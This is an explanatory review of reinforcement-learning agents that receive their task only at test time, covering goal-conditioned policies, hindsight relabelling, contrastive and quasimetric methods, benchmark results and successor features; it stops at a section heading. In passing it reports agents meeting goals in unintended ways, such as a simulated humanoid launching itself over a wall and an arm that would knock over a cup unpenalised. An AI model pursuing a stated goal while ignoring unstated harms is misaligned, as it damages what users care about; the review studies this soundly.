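# Agents given their task at test time: generalising to unseen goals, and doing so safely

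## The problem: one agent, many tasks, and a task named only after training

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a program, the agent, to choose actions that earn a high total score over time. In the textbook version, the scoring rule stays the same. For example, an agent trains to win at backgammon and then plays backgammon. The problem is harder when agents receive their task at test time, the period after training when people use them. One agent must then handle a whole family of tasks, and the user may well pick an unseen task, one the agent did not train on.

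### A quadcopter with a new destination

An experiment with a small simulated drone contains all the parts of the problem. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to fly a quadcopter to certain points in space, then tested it on other points. The quadcopter's *state* at each moment is twelve numbers that give its position, its tilt angles and the corresponding velocities. The network responds with an *action*, four numbers that set the thrust at the rotors.

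Each step also yields a *reward*, a single number that scores the current state. Here the reward is minus the squared distance between the current state and the target state. A level, motionless quadcopter gets −4 when it is two units from its target, −1 when it is one unit away, and 0 at the target. The target state includes zero velocity and zero tilt, so a quadcopter that flies through the right point at speed gets a reward below 0. The target defines the *task*, so moving the target changes the reward for the same position.

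A *policy* is a rule that chooses actions from states. If the policy used only the state, the agent could not fly left for one user and right for another from the same starting point. This policy therefore takes the target as a second input, which makes it a *task-conditioned policy*.

Researchers compare policies by their *return*, the sum of rewards over time. Most discount it by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite, and it also favours reaching the goal early if the only reward comes on arrival. Slutzky and colleagues do not discount rewards. The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the expected return when the agent starts there and follows that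 policy.

Agents usually learn a good policy by trial and error, as training shifts them toward actions that led to higher returns. Slutzky and colleagues used another common method, *imitation learning*, in which a teacher policy that already flies well provides examples and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the teacher's on the same inputs. Both methods train on a limited set of targets, but the user may name a different one. In this experiment, the network matched its teacher closely on the training targets and less closely on new ones, and the drop was much larger when the teacher flew safely.

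### The formal problem

Write $\Theta$ for the set of all tasks, which for the quadcopter means all target positions. Training uses a subset $\Theta_{\text{train}}$, and the test tasks $\Theta_{\text{test}}$ lie outside it. Each task $\theta$ has its own reward function $r_\theta(s,a)$, and the policy $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$ gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the task is $\theta$. The expected return of the policy on one task is

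$$J(\pi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the expectation averages over chance in the environment and in the policy itself. The aim is a policy with a high average return on the test tasks,

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P_{\text{test}}}\big[J(\pi,\theta)\big],$$

where $P_{\text{test}}$ says how often each test task comes up. Training has to pursue that aim with nothing but $\Theta_{\text{train}}$. Sohn, Oh and Lee (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies*, state essentially this problem, with the explicit condition that the training and test sets have no member in common.

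Nothing in these formulas connects the two sets. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is easy to construct collections of tasks in which training on some does not help with the others. They suspect that something like the "no free lunch" theorem holds here, so that a method which generalises better in one collection may generalise worse in another. Any claim that an agent "generalises to new tasks" therefore depends on an assumption about what the tasks share. For the quadcopter, we assume that the physics stays the same and that nearby targets require similar flying.

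The objective is also an average over tasks, so an agent that flies safely to ninety-nine targets but clips a wall on the way to the hundredth can still score well, particularly if the reward measures only distance to the target. This is one reason why limits in much of the safety literature are expressed as constraints, separate from the reward.

### Four settings that people confuse

Suppose the quadcopter has trained on fifty targets. Classical multi-task learning tests it on the same fifty. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), who present the *Meta-World* benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, state that multi-task learning has no separate set of test tasks and that researchers usually report average performance over the training tasks. A high multi-task score therefore shows that one network can learn to perform fifty tasks, but it gives no evidence of how well the network would do on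 a fifty-first.

Meta-reinforcement learning does test agents on new tasks, but it lets them practise on those tasks first. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the central case as adapting within a few episodes (an episode is one attempt from start to finish) to a new task from the same distribution as the training tasks. The quadcopter might get no coordinates, only a reward that rises as it nears an undisclosed point, and it would need a flight or two to find that point. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores such an agent by its cumulative return over the first $k$ episodes on the new task, a natural measure that includes its early mistakes.

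In zero-shot learning, the agent receives the task specification and must perform the task without practice. Definitions vary in strictness. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, rule out both further training and explicit planning at test time, because either would produce behaviour that the agent had not already stored. The field also forbids "substantial computation", a phrase they admit is vague. As a reference point, they propose "instant extraction", which holds when the computation needed to obtain the right policy does not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has stored. Some methods that most researchers in the field accept as zero-shot fail this test because they search through stored policies for the best one, and Di Ventura and colleagues leave these in a grey zone.

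Kirk and colleagues use "zero-shot" more broadly. They call an agent zero-shot if it gets no training in the test situations and no data from them beforehand, but they allow it to adapt within a single episode. A walking robot would qualify if it noticed in its first seconds that the floor was slippery and shortened its stride. What follows mainly concerns the narrower sense, in which a zero-shot agent performs an unseen task with no further training and no practice on it.

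Goal-conditioned learning is defined by the kind of task, a state to reach, rather than by how much practice the agent gets. This difference is probably where most of the confusion starts. The quadcopter is goal-conditioned because every task is a target state, and zero-shot because it gets no trial flights to the new target. A goal-conditioned agent tested only on the goals it trained on would be a multi-task agent.

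### Ways of naming a task

The input that tells an agent which task to do is the *task specification*. It comes in several forms.

- A **goal state**, such as the coordinates at which the quadcopter should come to rest.
- A **reward function**, which can describe tasks that have no single end point, for instance flying as high as possible while using little thrust. In one method that Di Ventura and colleagues review, the agent receives a sample of states, each paired with its reward, and a network compresses the sample into a short list of numbers.
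- A few **episodes of experience**. In the simplest Meta-World test the robot arm cannot observe the goal position and has to work it out from what happens when it moves.
- A **logical structure**. Sohn and colleagues give their agent a graph of subtasks joined by AND and OR conditions: lighting a furnace requires firewood or coal, and each subtask carries its own reward. The graph lists what depends on what, and the agent has to find a good order within a time limit.
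- A **sentence**. Slutzky and colleagues also trained a language model to operate customer-management software through a text-based browser, and there the task is an instruction in English, such as creating an account under a given name and email address.

Many methods encode the specification as a *task vector*, usually written $z$, and give the policy $z$ instead of the original input. This step can be trivial for goals, because a goal state is already a list of numbers, but it is most of the difficulty for arbitrary reward functions. The encoding has to keep the information that matters for behaviour and place similar tasks close together, or the policy has no basis for generalising. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that two different reward functions can call for exactly the same behaviour, so observing an agent's behaviour is not enough to tell which one it was pursuing.

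The forms also differ in how much they leave unspecified. A goal state specifies the outcome but not how to reach it. A reward function can score every step along the way, but it captures everything that matters only if its author thought to include it. A sentence depends on a lot of context that the speaker leaves unstated.

### How new is a new task?

"Unseen" tasks vary widely in difficulty. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent trained under varying friction and gravity. In some training runs, friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1; in the others, gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. Testing the agent with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 requires *interpolation* between values seen in training. Setting both to 0.5 requires *combinatorial interpolation*, because the agent has seen each value but not the pair. Setting friction to 0.2 requires *extrapolation*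 beyond the training range.

The same distinctions apply to tasks. A quadcopter trained on targets between one and three metres up interpolates when its target is at two metres and extrapolates when it is at ten. Sohn and colleagues test their agent on subtask graphs larger than any in training. This is extrapolation in size, though the graphs are made of familiar parts.

Difficulty also depends on whether the thing that varies has an order. An agent trained on several heights can be tested on a height in between, but kinds of object, such as drawers and windows, have no in-between values. Following earlier work, Kirk and colleagues rank interpolation along an ordered quantity as likely the easiest case, then new combinations that involve unordered categories, then extrapolation along an ordered quantity, and finally a wholly new category. They see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement-learning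 policy to behave correctly on values entirely outside its training, unless the method brings in prior knowledge. This exception has become more important since 2021, because a language model has a great deal of prior knowledge from text before its first task.

The labels describe how a new task's specification relates to those seen in training, but the behaviour it requires may not relate to the trained behaviour in the same way. For example, a target halfway between two training targets counts as interpolation. If a wall runs between the training targets, the right route to the new target may resemble neither of the routes to them, or may switch abruptly from one to the other as the target moves a few centimetres.

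Friction and gravity are features of the environment, so changing them does not give the agent a new task. Kirk and colleagues treat new environments and new tasks under one formalism, a family of decision problems indexed by a *context*. The context can change the reward, the dynamics (how the world responds to actions), the starting states, or what the agent observes. In their example of a self-driving car, all four vary. The destination changes the reward, and this is the only change that makes a new task. The road surface changes the dynamics, a different city changes where the car starts, and the weather changes what its cameras pick up.

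Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the starting state, 29 the observations and 20 the reward, but none varied the reward alone. Much of what the field had learned about generalisation by then concerned new layouts and appearances. Di Ventura and colleagues vary only the reward, which isolates the new task but assumes that the world never changes. That assumption rarely holds for a deployed agent, because conditions can change along with the task, as when a user names a new destination and the wind picks up on the way.

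### Origins

The idea of giving the goal to the policy as an input predates deep learning by two decades. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is running. Her standard of comparison was Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state for one fixed reward. Her own algorithm, DG-learning, estimates $DG(s,a,g)$, the expected number of steps to reach goal $g$ from state $s$ when the agent starts with action $a$. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ the estimate shifts toward one step plus the best estimate from the new state:

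$$DG(s,a,g)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,DG(s,a,g)+\alpha\big(1+\min_{a'}DG(s',a',g)\big),$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift, and the estimate is zero once $s$ equals $g$.

A companion paper, Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, explains why this transfers so well. The move from $s$ to $s'$ doesn't depend on which goal the agent was pursuing, so the algorithm can apply the same update for every possible $g$ at once. A delivery robot on its way to the mail room also improves its estimates for the kitchen. Kaelbling reports that, with this addition, DG-learning coped with changing goals using about a tenth of the data that Q-learning needed. But it needs more memory. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, DG-learning stores 4 million numbers, compared with 4,000 for Q-learning. And since the algorithm keeps a separate entry for every goal, it can serve a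 goal the agent has never pursued only if the agent has reached that place before.

In Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), the tasks come from inside the agent. Its controllers, called managers, are stacked in levels, and each issues a command to the level below. That command becomes part of the lower level's state, as a target does for the quadcopter. The lower level earns reward for carrying out the command, even when the command was a mistake and doesn't help achieve the overall goal. In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, this system learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning at first but later overtook it. When the experimenters moved the goal, the system first had to unlearn searching the old spot. It then explored efficiently because its lower levels had already learned to cross the maze in any direction. Dayan and Hinton had barely tuned either system and advised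 caution in interpreting the learning curves.

They remark that commands have no meaning to a lower level before training, and that afterwards a command's meaning is simply how it changes the lower level's choices. This holds for every task-conditioned policy since. Nothing guarantees that a command absent from training will have the meaning its sender intended.

### Why the setting matters now

In 1993 the taskable robot was mostly a motivating example. Slutzky and colleagues describe multi-task use as the predominant form of agentic AI today. A language-model agent acts through tools such as a browser, on a task that a user gives it in words long after its training has ended. A vehicle that takes a destination from its passenger also gets its task long after training. Training on every possible request is usually impractical, so the developer has to hope that competence carries over to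 the rest.

Letting such an agent learn each new task on the spot has its own drawbacks. When Kirk and colleagues wrote their survey, they judged reinforcement learning neither safe nor data-efficient enough to train from scratch in the real world. They also noted that high-stakes uses may require expensive verification before deployment, and a model that keeps learning would have to be verified again after each update. A fixed model that handles new tasks zero-shot needs to be verified only once. But the auditor can test only some of the tasks, and the user may ask for one that wasn't tested.

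## Reaching a given state: goal-conditioned policies

A goal state is the simplest task specification, because the agent already takes states as input and can take one more. Later methods kept Kaelbling's idea of learning about many goals from the same experience but replaced her table with a neural network, which can produce an output for a goal it never trained on.

### One value function for all goals

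Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained networks to compute $Q(s,a,g;w)$, where $w$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The output estimates the return when the agent starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and then does its best to reach goal $g$. A goal-conditioned policy follows directly, since the agent can compare the actions open to it and take the one with the highest value for the current goal:

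$$\pi(s,g)=\arg\max_a Q(s,a,g;w).$$

Such a *universal value function* can cover new goals because nearby goals usually have similar values. Suppose a robot in an empty room earns a reward of 1 on arrival, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A goal 20 steps away is worth $0.99^{20} \approx 0.818$ and a goal 22 steps away about 0.802. A network that fits both values and varies smoothly between the two goals will return about 0.81 for the goal 21 steps away, which is correct, although it never trained on that goal. The estimate can be far off where a wall separates neighbouring goals, as with the quadcopter's targets.

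Schaul and colleagues got their best results from a network with two branches. One turns the state into a short list of numbers $\phi(s)$, the other turns the goal into a list $\psi(g)$ of the same length, and the value is their inner product $\phi(s)^\top\psi(g)$. In the terms of the previous section, $\psi(g)$ is a task vector. To train the branches, they wrote the known values into a grid with a row for each state and a column for each goal, found the short lists whose inner products best reproduce the grid, and then trained each branch to output its lists. This took about a tenth as much training as fitting the whole network at once.

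In a small grid world, a network trained on a random half of all possible goals produced useful policies for the other half. A harder test used a maze of four rooms, with training goals in three of them and test goals in the fourth. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and optimal movement 100 per cent, the policy reached 24 per cent. Even this score depended on the network having processed the fourth room's squares as possible positions of the agent, though never as goals, and on its state and goal branches sharing some of their weights.

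### Why sparse rewards defeat naive training

In those tests the experimenters supplied the correct values. An agent that learns by trial and error has to learn them itself, which is difficult when it is rewarded only if it reaches the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) isolates this difficulty in a toy problem. The state is a row of $n$ bits, and action $i$ flips bit $i$. Every episode starts with a random row and a random target row, and lasts $n$ flips. The reward is −1 at every step until the row matches the target.

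Anyone who understands the problem can solve it by flipping the bits that differ from the target, but an untrained agent has to find the target by chance. With 13 bits there are 8,192 possible rows and an episode visits at most 13 new ones, so the agent succeeds at most about once in 630 episodes. With 40 bits the chance falls to about one in 27 billion. Until the first success, every action in every state earns the same −1, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that rewarding the agent for visiting unfamiliar states doesn't help much, because it already sees plenty of different rows, but there are too many to search.

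One remedy is a *shaped* reward that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal, like the quadcopter's. This solves the bit problem, but when Andrychowicz and colleagues gave shaped rewards to a simulated robot arm that had to move objects, training failed on all three tasks. They suggest that such a reward penalises every push in the wrong direction. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box.

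### Hindsight relabelling

Hindsight Experience Replay keeps the reward function the same and changes the goal after the episode. For example, an agent that must turn 0000 into 1111 by flipping one bit at a time might flip bits 1, 3, 1 and 2. It ends at 0110, so the episode fails. The agent stores its four moves in memory with their rewards, as usual. It then stores the same moves again with 0110 as the goal and the rewards recomputed for that goal.

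| Move | Row after the move | Reward if the goal is 1111 | Reward if the goal is 0110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip bit 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 3 | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 1 | 0010 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 2 | 0110 | −1 | 0 |

The second copy contains a success. The agent then draws moves at random from the memory and updates $Q(s,a,g)$ on each, so it learns that flipping bit 2 in row 0010 reaches the goal 0110.

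This is legitimate for the reason Kaelbling gave in 1993, that the effect of a flip does not depend on the goal the agent was pursuing. The procedure needs an *off-policy* learning algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose, and a way to compute the reward for the substituted goal. That goal need not be a state. The agent could rescore its old moves under any reward function it can evaluate, and Schaul and colleagues had already allowed $g$ to describe an arbitrary reward. The agent in the example wasted a move by flipping bit 1 on and off again, but this does little harm because the algorithm doesn't copy the path. It uses each move as evidence about where a flip leads, and can combine it with evidence from other episodes.

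A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the problem only up to 13 bits without relabelling, but easily solved it with 50 bits when relabelling was added. With 50 bits there are about $10^{15}$ possible targets, so practically every target is new to the agent. This generalisation to unseen goals is striking, but the problem makes it easier because the bits don't interact, so a rule learned for each bit covers all the combinations.

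The robot arm had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. Its only feedback was whether the object was at the target. The learning algorithm solved none of these tasks on its own, but solved all three almost perfectly with relabelling. To make lifting easier to learn, half of its training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. The lifting policy was trained entirely in simulation. On a physical robot it succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts, then in 5 of 5 after retraining in simulation with noise in the observed positions, though five attempts is a small sample.

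Andrychowicz and colleagues also compared ways to choose the substitute goals. Picking states the agent reached later in the same episode worked best, with four or eight such goals for each stored move. More than eight made performance worse, because the original goals then made up too little of the data. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found the same trade-off when they added relabelling to AlphaZero, a method that plans by searching ahead through possible moves. On a 50-bit task and in a small maze, the number of relabelled samples mattered more than any other setting they varied. The agent struggled to learn with too few, and its training became less stable with too many.

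### Contrastive learning: how likely is this state to follow?

Relabelling began as an addition to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can nearly replace the rest of the algorithm. The method needs no reward signal. It trains a network to distinguish states that followed an action from states that did not.

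Training takes a state and action $(s,a)$ from memory and pairs them with a state $s^{+}$ that came later in the same episode. The delay is random and shorter delays are more likely; with $\gamma = 0.99$ it averages about a hundred steps. Training also pairs $(s,a)$ with a state $s^{-}$ drawn at random from the whole memory. A function $f$, the *critic*, scores each pair as an inner product $\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g)$, much as in the two-branch network above, and training adjusts it to maximise

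$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(f(s,a,s^{+})\big)+\log\big(1-\sigma\big(f(s,a,s^{-})\big)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability that the pair is genuine. So the objective rewards high scores for states that really followed and low scores for random ones. The best possible critic is

$$f^{*}(s,a,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)},$$

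where $p(g\mid s,a)$ is the probability (strictly, a density when states are continuous) of finding the agent in $g$ after the random delay, and $p(g)$ is the same probability without knowing where it started. If an action makes $g$ four times as likely as usual, the critic's score is $\log 4$, and $\sigma(\log 4)=0.8$.

This score contains a value function. If the reward for goal $g$ is $1-\gamma$ times the probability of reaching $g$ at the next step, the expected discounted return equals $p(g\mid s,a)$. The remaining factor $p(g)$ does not depend on the action, so the action with the highest score is also the most likely to lead to the goal.

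The equivalence is imperfect because the memory holds behaviour from episodes with many different goals. The critic therefore estimates how often the agent arrives at $g$ when pursuing goals in general, rather than when trying to reach $g$. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round of training still yields a policy about as good as the last one or better. The proof covers only small, finite problems with a perfect critic, and it requires discarding episodes whose behaviour depended too much on the goal. In practice this filter can hurt performance, and they left it out of their main experiments.

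The method still did well. When the networks received numerical states, it was the only method to solve the hardest task, moving an object from one bin to another, and it outperformed ordinary relabelling on both pushing tasks. But a method that models future states explicitly did better at steering a four-legged "ant" robot through a small maze.

### Quasimetric learning: value as a distance

Contrastive learning treats each pair of state and goal separately, but the values of different pairs constrain one another. If a robot can get from the door to the desk in 5 steps and from the desk to the window in 4, it can get from the door to the window in at most 9. Write $d(s,g)$ for the lowest total cost of getting from $s$ to $g$. For any waypoint $w$,

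$$d(s,g)\le d(s,w)+d(w,g).$$

This is the triangle inequality, which ordinary distance also obeys. Unlike ordinary distance, $d$ can depend on the direction of travel. For example, a car rolls down a hill more easily than it climbs back. A function that obeys the triangle inequality and is zero from any state to itself, but need not be symmetric, is called a *quasimetric*. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves that the optimal costs always form a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric gives the optimal costs of some problem. A problem with a single fixed goal has no such structure to exploit, because its optimal value can be any function of the state.

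Their method uses a network whose output satisfies the triangle inequality whatever its weights. Training then solves

$$\max_{d}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,g}\big[d(s,g)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,s')\le c(s,s')\ \text{for every observed move},$$

where $c(s,s')$ is the cost of the move. It may seem odd to look for shortest paths by making distances as large as possible. Wang and colleagues compare the problem to two objects joined by several chains. If you pull the objects apart, the shortest chain goes taut, and the gap between them equals its length. Suppose that moves from A to B and from B to C cost 1 each, and that a detour from A to C costs 3. The triangle inequality limits $d(A,C)$ to 2 along the first route and 3 along the second. Maximising pushes it up to 2, where the shorter route stops it.

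This works even if no episode contains both A and C. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the method provably recovers the optimal costs to within a small error, even between states that are far apart. But the derivation assumes a deterministic world, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result.

### Goals further away than any in training

Agents practise mostly on short trips, but users may want long ones. *Stitching* means combining pieces of different journeys into a route that no single journey followed. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests stitching along with other skills. The agent learns *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded movements without rewards, and cannot try anything out while learning. It then has to reach test goals directly. The benchmark's 85 datasets include mazes, a robot arm and a drawing task.

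Some maze datasets contain long journeys between random points. In the "stitch" versions, no journey is longer than four cells, so the agent may have to join up to eight journeys to reach a test goal. The table gives average percentage success rates over five test goals and eight training runs for the contrastive method, the quasimetric method and a *hierarchical* method, which learns one policy to choose nearby subgoals and another to reach them.

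| Agent and maze | Recorded journeys | Contrastive | Quasimetric | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, large | long | 39 | 86 | 58 |
| Point, large | short | 0 | 84 | 13 |
| Ant, large | long | 83 | 75 | 91 |
| Ant, large | short | 11 | 18 | 67 |
| Ant, giant | long | 16 | 14 | 65 |
| Ant, giant | short | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Point, with teleporters | long | 24 | 4 | 18 |

The contrastive method's performance collapses when the recorded journeys are short, and its formula may explain why. If a goal eight cells away never follows a given state in any recorded journey, the optimal score for that pair is as low as possible for every action, so the scores give the policy no basis for choosing a direction. Eysenbach and colleagues had reported that the contrastive method achieved the best results on five of six older offline ant mazes, but Park and colleagues classify those mazes as not testing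 stitching.

The quasimetric method loses little performance in the large maze when the agent is a simple moving point, as expected from the triangle inequality, but with the ant its score drops from 75 to 18 per cent. The ant has to coordinate eight joints as well as find its way, so correct geometry evidently isn't enough when states are this complicated. Choosing subgoals helps the ant a lot in the large maze, but no method scores above 2 per cent in the giant one.

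The last row gives results for a maze with teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. The quasimetric method does badly here because it assumes a deterministic world. It limits the distance for every move it has observed, including the lucky ones, so a single jump that landed near the goal is enough to make the teleporter look like a reliable short cut. The method's success rate was 4 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for a simpler value-learning method.

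*Horizon generalisation* is the property that a policy which succeeds on nearby goals also succeeds on distant ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects it with *planning invariance*, meaning that the policy takes the same action for a distant goal as it would for a waypoint on the way there. If a planning-invariant policy is optimal for all goals within ten steps, it also starts correctly towards a goal twenty steps away, because it acts as it would for a waypoint it can already reach. It can repeat this until it arrives. Without planning invariance, success on nearby goals does not guarantee success on distant ones. To prove this, one can take a policy that is perfect up to some distance and change its actions to wrong ones for goals one step further. A policy can therefore succeed on every nearby goal and fail on all the rest, so tests on nearby goals alone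 cannot show that it will reach distant ones.

Larger networks may help in practice. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents that gathered their own experience, and deepened their networks from the usual 4 layers to 64 and in some cases 1,024. They counted how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied this number by 2 to 5 in robot-arm tasks, by more than 20 in long ant mazes and by more than 50 in tasks with a simulated humanoid. The largest ratios are partly due to how badly the 4-layer agent did, since a fiftyfold improvement is possible only if it spent at most 20 steps near the goal. But depth also changed how the humanoid moved, as it fell over or threw itself towards the target with 4 layers and walked there upright with 16.

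One of their experiments tests longer trips. An ant trained in a U-shaped maze on starts and goals at most 3 units apart and then had to reach goals up to 6 units away around a wall. Networks with 4 layers reached only the easiest goal, 4 units from the start, while those with 64 sometimes reached the hardest. In a related maze, the shallow critic seemed to score positions by straight-line distance, ignoring the wall, while the deep critic's scores followed the corridor. This is good evidence for some stitching, although the 3-unit limit applied to the goals the ant was given and not necessarily to where it wandered, so it may have made longer trips during training.

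Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues also tried deeper networks offline, on OGBench, but found little evidence of improvement, and 4 layers often did best. Part of the online gain came from exploration, because deeper agents collected more varied data. When trained on a shallow agent's data, a deep network did as badly as a shallow one. But the deep network did better when both learned from the same good data, so exploration does not fully explain the difference. For now, depth seems to extend the range of goals an agent can reach when it can gather its own experience, but these results leave the hardest offline stitching problems unsolved.

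### What a goal state cannot express

Even if an agent could reach every state it was given, a user would have trouble telling it what to do, because a goal state describes one moment and most tasks depend on more than one.

A target position leaves open how the agent gets there. In a U-shaped maze, a humanoid controlled by a 256-layer network learned to fold forward and launch itself over the wall, and sometimes to sit on top and wriggle across. Both solutions are correct, since the reward depended only on being near the goal. A target position could not specify that the humanoid should walk round the wall.

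The goal also doesn't specify what to avoid on the way. Some of the grid worlds that Schaul and colleagues used contain lava that kills the agent. An agent following a good value function avoids the lava, but only because a dead agent never reaches the goal. A hazard that neither stops nor delays the agent has no effect on the value. In the experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the robot arm's goal was to get the box within a few centimetres of a given position. If there had been a cup on the table, the arm would have received no penalty for knocking it off.

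A more detailed goal only partly solves this. OGBench gives its agents a complete state as the goal, which would include the cup's final position. But then the user also has to specify every joint angle of the arm, whether or not it matters, and might describe a state that cannot be reached. The goal would also still cover only the final state, so an arm that swept the cup through a candle flame and set it back in place would match it exactly. Keeping the cup out of the flame requires a constraint on the whole path.

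Other tasks have no end state. A quadcopter patrolling a building passes through the same positions on every lap, and reaching any one of them does not complete the task. Such tasks need a reward function, and Eysenbach and colleagues left open how their method might extend to arbitrary reward functions.

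## Optimising a reward function given at test time

A reward function can express requests that a goal state cannot, such as "stay near the door but keep off the carpet". It is also harder to give to an agent, because it assigns a number to every state. One option is to compress the reward into a task vector and train a universal value function that takes that vector as input instead of a goal. Most of the methods below rely on the fact that the time a fixed policy spends in each state does not depend on the reward. During training, the agent can therefore learn how much time policies will spend in each state, and it needs the reward only at test time.

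### Counting future visits

Dayan introduced the *successor representation* in 1993. For a fixed policy $\pi$ it records the expected discounted number of visits to each state $s^+$ when the agent starts in $s$:

$$M^{\pi}(s,s^{+})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s^{+}\}\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the agent is in $s^+$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The value of the policy under any reward $r$ is then a weighted sum:

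$$V^{\pi}_r(s)=\sum_{s^{+}}M^{\pi}(s,s^{+})\,r(s^{+}).$$

A robot is in a hall with one-way doors to a kitchen and a study, and the discount factor is 0.5. Under one policy, the robot is in the kitchen from step 1 onwards, so its discounted time there is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, and its time in the study is 0. Under a policy that sends it to the study, these totals are swapped. A user then offers a reward of 0.2 for each step in the kitchen and 0.7 for each step in the study. The kitchen policy is worth 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.2, and the study policy is worth 0.7. The robot can therefore calculate that it should enter the study, even though it never received a reward in training.

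The robot can learn $M$ from ordinary movement, much as it would learn a value function. Each entry equals 1 if the robot is in $s^+$ now, plus $\gamma$ times the expected entry for the next state. From the kitchen, the count for the kitchen is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. From the hall, it is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, as before.

This gives the value of a known policy under a new reward, but it does not find the best policy. The house has only two policies worth comparing, but a small grid maze with 104 squares and four actions has $4^{104}$ deterministic policies, more than $10^{62}$.

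### Successor features and a library of policies

Counting visits state by state also fails when there are infinitely many states. *Successor features* replace the states with $d$ features, numbers $\phi(s)$ that describe a state, and record their expected discounted totals:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)=\phi(s)^\top w$, then the return is the same weighted sum of the feature totals, $Q^{\pi}_r(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^\top w$. In the house, the features could be "in the kitchen" and "in the study". The two policies have totals (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the user's reward has weights (0.2, 0.7), so the returns are 0.2 and 0.7. If the user supplies rewards for a sample of states instead of a formula, the agent can find the weights by least squares.

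A reward that the features cannot express is lost at this step. Suppose the house also has a cellar, where both features are 0. A reward of 1 for each step in the cellar and 0 elsewhere gives the weights (0, 0), the same as no reward at all. The robot will not go to the cellar on purpose, even if one of its stored policies leads there.

To get from evaluating policies to choosing actions, Barreto and colleagues, in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proposed *generalised policy improvement*. The agent stores several policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ with their successor features. In each state it computes the value of every action under every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value found:

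$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\,\max_i\,\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w.$$

If the values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy in every state, and it can do better. Suppose the kitchen leads to a pantry, which now carries a reward of 1 per step, and one of the robot's stored policies stays in the hall if it starts there, but walks to the pantry if it starts in the kitchen. Starting from the hall, that policy earns nothing. But the value of entering the kitchen and following the policy from there is 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, so the combined policy enters the kitchen and continues to the pantry. Di Ventura and colleagues state the guarantee as a strict inequality, which cannot hold when one of the stored policies is optimal.

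The search becomes slower as the library grows, and the agent may still behave poorly if the library has no suitable policy. *Universal successor features*, which Borsa and colleagues introduced in 2019, replace the library with a single network. The network computes $\psi(s,a,w)$, the feature totals of the policy that is optimal for the weights $w$, and the agent takes the action that maximises $\psi(s,a,w)^\top w$. The network must generalise across weight vectors, much as the universal value functions of the previous section must generalise across goals.

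Someone still has to choose the features before knowing the tasks. Reaching arbitrary goals would take one feature per goal state, or infinitely many in a continuous space. A network can learn the features instead, but Di Ventura and colleagues point out that if it learns them with a separate objective, they may not suit the successor features built on them.

### Forward-backward representations

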